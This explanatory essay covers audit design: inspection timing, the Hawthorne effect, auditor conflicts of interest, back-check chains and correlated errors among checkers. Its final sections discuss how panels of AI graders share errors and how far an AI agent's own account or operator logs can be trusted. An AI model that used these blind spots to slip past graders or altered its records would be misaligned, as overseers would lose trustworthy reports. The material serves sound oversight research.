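Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, reach a different conclusion by changing what an inspection can reveal. In the model by Varas and colleagues, a firm with low quality can recover before the inspector arrives. Ball and Knoepfle consider a worker whose shirking leaves permanent evidence, and who loses the job if an inspection finds it. The worker can't remove it before a known inspection date, so random timing is no longer automatically better. If effort doesn't affect how long the project lasts, and inspections always detect past shirking, the best fixed and random schedules cost the same.

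The better choice between them depends on the type of work. Suppose effort mainly brings breakthroughs, as it does for an entrepreneur developing a product, and the project ends when one arrives. Someone who works hard will often finish before a distant inspection date, so the inspection may never be necessary. Someone who shirks will probably still be on the project and get caught. Periodic inspections are best in this case because a fixed date deters shirking, often without an inspection having to take place.

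When effort mainly prevents breakdowns, as it does for a guard at a nuclear plant, an inspection far in the future is a weak deterrent, because a guard who shirks may cause a disaster and lose the job before the inspector arrives. Random timing is best because an inspection could always come soon. Ball and Knoepfle also find a reason to space inspections out when an inspection can miss past shirking, because a worker who has just passed one would probably pass another the next day. For some jobs, the best schedule is again an audit-free period followed by random checks.

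Both models assume that inspectors will do what they promised. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a firm observes its own compliance and reports any breach. While the firm admits to a breach, the regulator fines it but doesn't inspect it. While the firm reports compliance, the regulator inspects it periodically and imposes the maximum fine if the report was false. Fines are lower for early confessions, so that firms don't hide a breach in the hope of fixing it before the next inspection.

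If this system works, every report is true and the regulator knows what each inspection will find, so it has a reason to save money by skipping some. Fixed dates are best in this model because they let the firm check whether the regulator turns up. If the regulator misses an inspection, the firm concludes that nobody is watching and stops making an effort, so the regulator has to keep inspecting. With random dates, the firm can't tell a skipped inspection from an ordinary gap between inspections.

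Self-reporting alone doesn't produce this result. Achim and Knoepfle find that random inspections would be cheaper, even with self-reporting, if the regulator could commit to them. They suggest having one body draw up the schedule and another carry it out, and keeping public records that anyone can verify. Their motivating example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and a congressional investigation blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the American aviation regulator.

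For someone auditing a metric, the most useful distinction among these models is whether the auditee can put things right just before the check. Announcing the date does little harm when the auditor examines a year of records that nobody can alter, but surprise helps much more when the auditor measures conduct that leaves no trace, such as emissions on a given day.

### Visits without warning

Keeping an audit's date secret stops people from preparing, but they can still react once the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, makes unannounced visits every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation or damage its reputation.

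Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who were admitted during an unannounced accreditation visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during visits had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower for admissions during visits (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). Across the 244,787 admissions during visits, that would mean about 290 fewer deaths.

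The fall was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the death rate was 5.93% during visits and 6.41% at other times. The adjusted difference there was 0.38 percentage points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.74. Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be very small. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, because the real fall was larger than 99.5% of the results when the researchers randomly shuffled the visit dates 1,000 times.

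It isn't clear what the hospitals did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in length of stay, rates of a common hospital infection or their measures of patient safety. In *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School, Miller reports that the researchers suggested staff were more alert while inspectors were watching. If so, patients did receive better care during the inspection. But the inspectors were assessing an unusually good week, and the death rate returned to normal after they left.

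Hidden observers can measure how much people change their behavior when they know someone is watching. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared open and secret observation of hospital staff, using observers with the same training. The rate of hand-washing was 24 percentage points higher when staff knew about the observers, and earlier studies had found differences of 7 to 34 points. The size of the effect also varied by occupation and place, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone's score. For example, open observation has suggested that doctors wash their hands less often than nurses, but that comparison could be wrong if one group reacts more strongly to being watched.

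Secrecy makes an audit more accurate but can weaken deterrence. *Visible or Covert?* describes the same trade-off in ticket inspection. Uniformed inspectors make passengers think they are more likely to get caught, which discourages fare dodging. Plain-clothes inspectors give passengers less chance to react, so they should catch more fare dodgers. An organisation that wants both accuracy and deterrence could use visible checks to influence behaviour and a smaller number of hidden ones to measure it.

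An unannounced visit may also be less of a surprise than it seems. Inspectors visit American nursing homes without warning, but Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) point out in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that such inspections often follow a predictable schedule. Suppose a hospital knows that its next visit is equally likely to fall in any month from the 19th to the 36th after the last one. It then knows that nobody will come in the first 18 months. The chance of a visit in month 19 is 1 in 18. If nobody has come by the start of month 35, the chance that month is 1 in 2, and if nobody comes then either, a visit in month 36 is certain.

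A constant monthly chance of a visit would remove this pattern, but it would leave some hospitals unchecked for a long time. If visits came every 27 months on average, about one hospital in ten would go more than five years without one. Where undetected decay is dangerous, auditors may prefer to set a maximum interval, even though visits become easier to predict as it approaches. They can reduce this predictability by inspecting a few hospitals again soon after their last visit, so that nobody can rule out an early return.

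### Behaviour after an audit

An audit can also change people's later behaviour. For tax, the best evidence again comes from random audits. Advani and colleagues followed people whom the British tax authority had selected at random from audit cases covering more than 50,000 returns between 1999 and 2009, and compared them with similar taxpayers who could have been selected but weren't.

Audited people reported more tax for years afterwards, with the greatest effect two years after the audited tax year. The effect remained statistically significant for five years and was close to zero by the eighth. The peak came late because audits are slow, and more than half of taxpayers had to file their next return before they knew the result. Over five years the average audited person paid an extra £1,230, about 1.5 times the £826 that the audit itself recovered. In the version of the paper published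 in 2023, Advani and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of all the revenue from audits to this change in reporting. A tax authority that counts only what its auditors recover will therefore do too few audits.

Advani and colleagues conclude that people reported more income after an audit because the authority then had a record of what they really earned. Fear of another audit doesn't explain the pattern well, since only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour. The effect also lasted longer for steadier kinds of income. Six years after its peak, the increase in reported pension income was still about 80% of its original size, while the increases for dividends and self-employment had almost vanished within three years. Someone whose pension was £10,000 last year can't easily claim that it is £6,000 now, but a plumber's profits might well have fallen. The estimates for separate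 kinds of income are imprecise, though the same pattern appeared in eight of ten comparisons within people who had two kinds.

Auditors have a reason to return sooner when the quantity they measure is volatile, because their last reading soon stops being useful for checking what the auditee reports.

Laboratory experiments have often found the opposite reaction. Participants receive an income, decide how much of it to declare and face occasional audits. Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2017), in *The bomb-crater effect of tax audits*, describe a repeated finding that honesty drops immediately after an audit. The name comes from First World War soldiers who sheltered in bomb craters, believing that a second bomb was unlikely to hit the same place. But Kasper and Alm (2022), in *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?*, looked for the effect in a new experiment and didn't find it.

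Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, tried to explain why laboratories and real tax systems give such different results. In their basic experiment, the chance of an audit was the same in every round, and the researchers kept reminding participants of it. Even so, participants thought another audit was less likely just after being audited, and they declared less. When participants didn't know the chance of an audit, the drop was smaller and no longer statistically significant. When audits targeted the people who declared least, as many real ones do, participants declared more after an audit.

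Part of the drop was a statistical artifact. Someone who already declares everything can't declare more after an audit, and many people in these experiments declare either everything or nothing. When Kasper and Rablen excluded such cases, the estimated effect in the basic version changed from a fall to a rise.

The bomb-crater effect rests on the belief that another audit is unlikely soon after the last one. This belief is mistaken when every round carries the same risk, but correct if auditors leave people alone after a check, as they would during the audit-free period in the model by Varas and colleagues. British taxpayers showed no drop in compliance after an audit, but few of them would have known their chance of a second one. Auditors who publish their rules can't assume that people won't know this chance.

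The quality of the audit matters too. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) put the average cost of a face-to-face tax audit in the United States at $6,418, against $564 for one by post, so the authority can do eleven postal audits for the cost of one face-to-face audit. But Kasper and Rablen cite research in which people became less honest after postal audits, which probably miss much of what taxpayers hide. Taxpayers whose postal audit misses something may conclude that d, the chance of detection, is lower than they thought, and more frequent postal audits would reinforce that belief.

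## Auditors with a reason not to find the problem

A well-timed audit is of little use if the auditor would rather not find a problem. In many markets, the organization being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. An auditor in that position may measure accurately but report a different result, or may not measure at all.

### How an auditor comes to agree with the client

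The most obvious pressure on auditors is that a client may replace them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. A large accounting firm can survive the loss of one client, but the career of the partner who runs that client's account may depend on keeping it. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that this pressure lowers audit quality.

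Price competition can make the problem worse. If a client wants only a clean report, the cheapest auditor is whoever does the least work. Factories in Gujarat said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an environmental audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Auditors may also hope to sell their clients other services. By 1999, services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits, so an auditor who upset a client could lose much more than the audit fee. Studies disagree about whether large consulting fees biased the audits. Many auditors also go on to work for their clients.

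Some auditors give in to these pressures without realising it. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that the main problem is biased judgement, not corruption. The bias can build up over time. Moore and Tetlock's paper describes an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year, excuses something slightly worse the next year to justify the first decision, and ends up helping to hide both.

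Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favor the company that hires them. They gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The problems had no clear right answer, so the experiment can't show which group was more accurate, and some of the difference may come from extra caution on the investor's behalf. But the client was imaginary and no fee was at stake, so real clients may well have more influence.

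A second experiment tested whether people could set their bias aside. Volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company, then gave the researchers a private valuation. They were offered a bonus for coming close to a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Advisers on a flat fee were biased too. In a third experiment, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.6 million, but their valuations were $2.6 million below the professors' figure. If professional auditors are similar, neither a flat fee nor the threat of prosecution will fully correct a bias they underestimate.

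### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and factories that filed no report could lose their water and electricity. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. In the first group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. They also introduced **back-checks**, in which a second party repeats a measurement unannounced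 to test the first measurer. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

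Plants may have caused some of that gap by running their filters properly on the day of the audit, since auditors arranged their visits in advance. But plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. They still weren't completely honest, as 39% of their particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

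Many of the same firms worked under both systems, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The comparison with back-checks also found a difference in the same direction within firms, but it used far fewer readings and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

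The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of plants within the limits hardly changed. That fits how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. They think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had a history of violations.

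The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They doubt that the parts would work well alone. Higher pay without back-checks would let auditors keep the money and go on inventing readings, and back-checks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to seem lenient to future clients. The timing gives some clues about the separate effects. Auditors under the new system already reported more honestly in the first year, before any of their pay depended on accuracy. When accuracy pay began, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after allowing for earlier trends, but other changes at the start of that year could have contributed.

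By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and accuracy checks for its environmental audits, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. They also require an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but that duty doesn't include back-checks. Another clause lets auditors accept work assigned by a project's owner, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

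### What inspectors find in financial audits

American companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. After accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB counts an audit as deficient if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for the six largest firms.

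| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. The rate for audits of brokerage firms was higher, at 66% in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

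The inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates don't represent all audits. A deficiency also concerns the auditor's evidence, so the figures don't mean that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' own association, makes a similar point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). All these firms work for the companies they audit, so the rates also can't show how much of the problem comes from who pays the auditor.

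The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, though it describes this explanation as speculative. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8%, and the post puts the odds of such a large fall from 2024 by chance at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can challenge findings before publication, and the board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating all of the previous year's on one day.

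Results from other firms and countries don't settle the matter. Inspectors still found faults in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they hadn't stopped looking, though political pressure might protect only the biggest firms. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, which found that the number of inspected audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022. But the American firms may have improved more than others. The deficiency rate is also the regulator's own internal metric, so it too can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure.

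### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, allow a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. Most charge the issuer, meaning the company or government that is borrowing, while a few charge investors who use the ratings.

Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging issuers instead of investors for bond ratings in 1974. Moody's had already made this change, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched and no different afterwards. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weak.

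That pattern suggests a conflict of interest, but the higher ratings could also have been better informed. Ratings can be checked against whether borrowers later default. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) does this and finds that agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they began charging issuers.

The most recent comparison, Qin and Zhou's *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (2025), covers three agencies that charge issuers and one, Egan-Jones, that charges investors. It finds neither payment model clearly better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, but was also more likely to reverse a change.

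Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. Those who already own a company's bonds may prefer flattering ones, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out. Some investors have another motive, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022), because capital rules require them to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. A generous rating lets them hold less capital against high-yielding bonds. This benefits both the rating agency and its customers but undermines the regulator's aims.

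Commercial pressure can still distort ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of debt that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so its general competence can't explain the difference.

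A competing auditor with different customers may help. A 2014 digest from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, summarises a study which found that S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. Investors could then compare ratings from two agencies with different reasons to be wrong. Who pays the auditor seems to matter less for credit ratings than for Gujarat's pollution audits, probably in part because defaults eventually expose a bad rating, while a false pollution reading may never be discovered.

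### Reputation, liability and long acquaintance

Defenders of the usual arrangement say that a firm with many clients shouldn't risk its reputation to please one of them, because an auditor's opinion is valuable only if people believe it. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But Moore and Tetlock's review found the evidence inconclusive on whether bigger firms resist pressure better. Arthur Andersen, one of the biggest, approved the accounts of Enron, WorldCom and Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years.

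Auditors also face lawsuits and prosecution, but these threats are distant and uncertain, while the loss of a client is immediate. A 1995 American law weakened the threat of lawsuits by making accounting firms liable only for their own share of the blame in many fraud cases. A partner may also gain from keeping a client even if the firm would be safer without it. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to professional standards, but senior managers overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

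A stronger argument for long assignments is that an auditor who has worked with a company for years knows where its accounts are complicated and where mistakes are likely. A newcomer may miss these problems. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may be better in complex businesses. But familiarity can also make an auditor sympathetic to the client, and several older studies found that audit decisions got worse as the relationship lengthened. Those studies can't show what would happen if the law forced companies to change auditors, because companies decide how long to keep their auditors and may keep the ones who cause the least trouble.

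Compulsory rotation of audit firms would give an auditor less time to get used to a client. It would also bring in someone with no past decisions to defend, which is why Moore and Tetlock's paper recommends it, though the paper doesn't test it. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported the idea before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress required only that the lead partner change every five years. A new partner from the same firm still has a reason to defend colleagues' past decisions and to keep the client.

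The Gujarat results suggest that rotation isn't enough by itself. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, yet under the old system auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. After three years the plant could choose another lenient auditor, and the departing one needed a lenient reputation to attract its next client. The limit may still have helped, but the experiment couldn't test this because every plant was subject to it. Still, a regulator that can assign auditors has much stronger evidence for the Gujarat package than for rotation.

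### Who audits the auditor

If auditors need checking, so do the people who check them. In practice this chain can be short, because the people at each level need to check only a fraction of the work below them.

Suppose auditors carry out 1,000 audits a year and each layer rechecks a random 20% of the previous layer's work. That means 200 back-checks, then 40 checks of the back-checks, then 8 checks of those. If p is the share that each layer rechecks and every check costs the same, the whole chain costs:

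total cost = cost of the audits × (1 + p + p² + …) = cost of the audits / (1 − p)

With p at 20%, even an endless chain would add only 25% to the cost of the audits.

Back-checking a small share of reports can be enough to deter cheating. The condition for deterring a factory, p × d × F ≥ g, applies to auditors too. Suppose a false report gains an auditor 20,000 rupees (g) and a back-check exposes it three times out of four (d). If 20% of reports are back-checked (p), the penalty (F) has to be at least 20,000/0.15, or about 133,000 rupees. That is about three audit fees at the Gujarat rate, and an auditor with 15 clients would lose much more than that if it lost its licence.

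One back-check can't prove that an auditor lied, because a plant's emissions may have changed in the ten days between visits. A pattern across many back-checks is more convincing. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on 15 plants and visit each three times a year, so back-checking 20% of its visits would cover about nine, each with readings for several pollutants. Over that many comparisons, ordinary variation tends to cancel out but consistent underreporting doesn't, so the researchers based pay on the average difference between auditors' readings and the back-checks.

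The chain can end with someone who gains nothing from a false reading. If g is zero, the condition holds even when p is zero, so nobody has to check that person's honesty. The last checker should therefore not depend on the auditee or the auditor for appointment, pay or future work. China's air-monitoring firms were not independent with respect to future work, because cities could offer them other contracts. The last checker also has to take a new measurement and be good at it. The final layer has few enough checks that a regulator, or a group of residents who breathe the air, could do them or attend in person.

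The engineering colleges in Gujarat met most of these conditions. They had long experience of measuring pollution, and the rules barred them from auditing the plants in the experiment, so none of those plants were their clients. But nobody back-checked the colleges, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. Bribing the last checker is also more valuable than bribing anyone else, because it protects every false report made at the levels below. Choosing the cases at random and revealing them late makes a bribe harder to arrange. The colleges used the same equipment and methods as the auditors, so their checks could expose dishonesty but not a fault in the method.

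A regulator can also test a checker with a case whose answer it already knows. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman, who proposes that whoever employs a checker should secretly change something at random and see whether the checker reports it. A pollution regulator, for example, could slip in a water sample with a known amount of contamination. This tests the checker without adding another layer of people, as long as the checker can't tell the planted samples from the real ones.

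The PCAOB in effect re-checks the work of American auditors, and a small outside check of its inspections could help explain its 2025 results. Its inspectors found about 20 deficient audits among the 256 they examined at the Big Four. If the true rate was still 20%, as in 2024, they or their superiors let about 31 others pass, or 13% of the 236 audits with no reported deficiency. An independent team that re-inspected 30 of those 236 at random, by the 2024 standards, would then find about four deficient ones on average, with only about a 1% chance of finding none. Such a team would struggle to get access because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. But companies can ask their own auditors which findings disappeared between the draft report and the final one, and Congress could probably demand the records.

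## Honest audits that miss the problem

An auditor who gains nothing from a flattering result can still report one. The auditor may have the same blind spot as the people who produced the metric, or work from records that the auditee can change. The auditee may recognise the test, or the auditor's own standard of comparison may have gone wrong. Changing who pays the auditor does little to fix any of these problems.

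### Checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose two people check the same accounts and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for the other too. Let pₐ and p_b be the shares of faults that the two checkers miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then:

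P(both miss) = pₐp_b + ρ√(pₐ(1 − pₐ)p_b(1 − p_b))

With ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so 12% of the errors get past both checkers instead of 4%. When the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it 60% of the time. Engineers call it **common-mode failure** when two checks miss the same fault because they share a component or a method.

Checkers can't easily tell from their own results that they tend to miss the same errors. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting how many fish are in both, and auditors can estimate the number of errors in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each checker finds 800. If their misses are unrelated, about 640 errors appear on both lists, and 800 × 800 / 640 gives the right total of 1,000. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, the lists share 720 errors and the estimate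 is 889. The checkers have found 880 different errors between them, so they conclude that about nine remain, when there are really 120.

Adding more checkers of the same kind helps less and less. If every pair has the same correlation, n checkers are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, two checkers are worth 1.3 and nine are worth 1.8. No panel, however large, is worth more than two.

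The effective number of checkers describes how reliable the panel's average verdict is, but it doesn't determine how many faults every checker misses. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a paper on auditing AI agents, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) compare two models in which each checker misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.44. In the first model, some faults are missed by every checker that shares a certain component, and nine checkers together miss 4.6% of faults. In the second, faults vary in difficulty, and nine checkers together miss only 0.9%. Comparing checkers two at a time can't distinguish these cases, so auditors need results from at least three checkers on the same faults.

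The 10% is an assumption, and the 0.44 comes from a panel of AI graders, which may not behave like auditors. The paper's more striking results depend on further assumptions. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second AI agent from the same model family as the first will find and report only 5.9% of the faults that leave a record and that the first agent missed. This assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have a shared cause and that the team reports 60% of what the agent finds. Under other values they tried, the result ranged from 2% to 16%. Their figure of 77.3% for an outside auditor with different technology and secure records also depends on assumed values.

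### Experiments on independence

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson's classic *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether programs written this way fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

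The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so one teacher's habits can't explain them. More than one student overlooked the same case in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought the instructions were clear but that some parts of the problem may be harder than others. They asked the students which parts had been most difficult and got surprisingly similar answers. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and that voting could still be useful even if it works less well than the theory predicts.

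The researchers decided which programs had failed by comparing them with a 28th program that they trusted, so they would have missed a fault shared by all 28. They considered this very unlikely and noted that such a fault would only have strengthened their conclusion. Some earlier experiments used two programs and treated agreement between them as proof that both were right, a method that can't reveal a shared fault.

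In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. The instructions called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three. Changing the AI model or the programming language didn't remove the problem.

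Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but most of that improvement came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group of three failed 419, but at the 95th percentile the number fell only from 429 to 419. A majority vote removes a mistake only when most of the group avoids it.

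*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 AI models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

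### Panels of AI graders

Developers often use AI models to grade other models' output, and some use a panel of graders to reduce the effect of any one model's biases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine graders from seven model families. In the main test, the graders decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders.

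All nine graders agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were all wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent graders of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member. In a second test of the same kind, the best single grader got 84.2% right and the panel got 77.7%.

Choosing graders from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. People seem to be more independent. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent ones.

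Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the graders' "errors" may have been reasonable minority views. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.7 graders on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 graders when choosing the better of two answers, a different task where the correct choice was clearer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Both studies used models that are no longer the best available, but this pattern gives little reason to expect the newest models' errors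 to be more independent.

Shared errors also bias the grades. If a grader would have made the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The graders also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

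The best remedy is a checker that works differently from the metric. A person with a stopwatch isn't affected by a fault in the hospital's software, and a rule that recalculates an invoice total doesn't share a language model's tendencies. Even these checkers can still share errors with the metric. If the person and the computer both use a definition of "arrival" that ignores ambulances, they will produce the same wrong figure.

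Auditors can estimate the correlation by planting known faults. Suppose they plant 100, and two checkers each miss 20, including 12 that both miss. Solving the formula for ρ gives (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault that the auditors thought of planting, so it leaves out any kind that everyone overlooks.

### Records that the auditee can change

Auditors can also apply a good method to bad evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could still tamper with it unnoticed. They designed the grades for AI agents, whose activity logs usually stay with the companies that run the agents or supply their models, but the idea applies to any organisation that keeps its own records.

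| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account of what it did | Any |
| 1 | Logs kept by the company that runs or supplies the agent | Changes by that company |
| 2 | Signed records, with a digital fingerprint that outsiders have witnessed | Invention of a false record before anyone takes the fingerprint |
| 3 | Records from secure hardware that certifies which program produced them | A compromise of the hardware or its certification |

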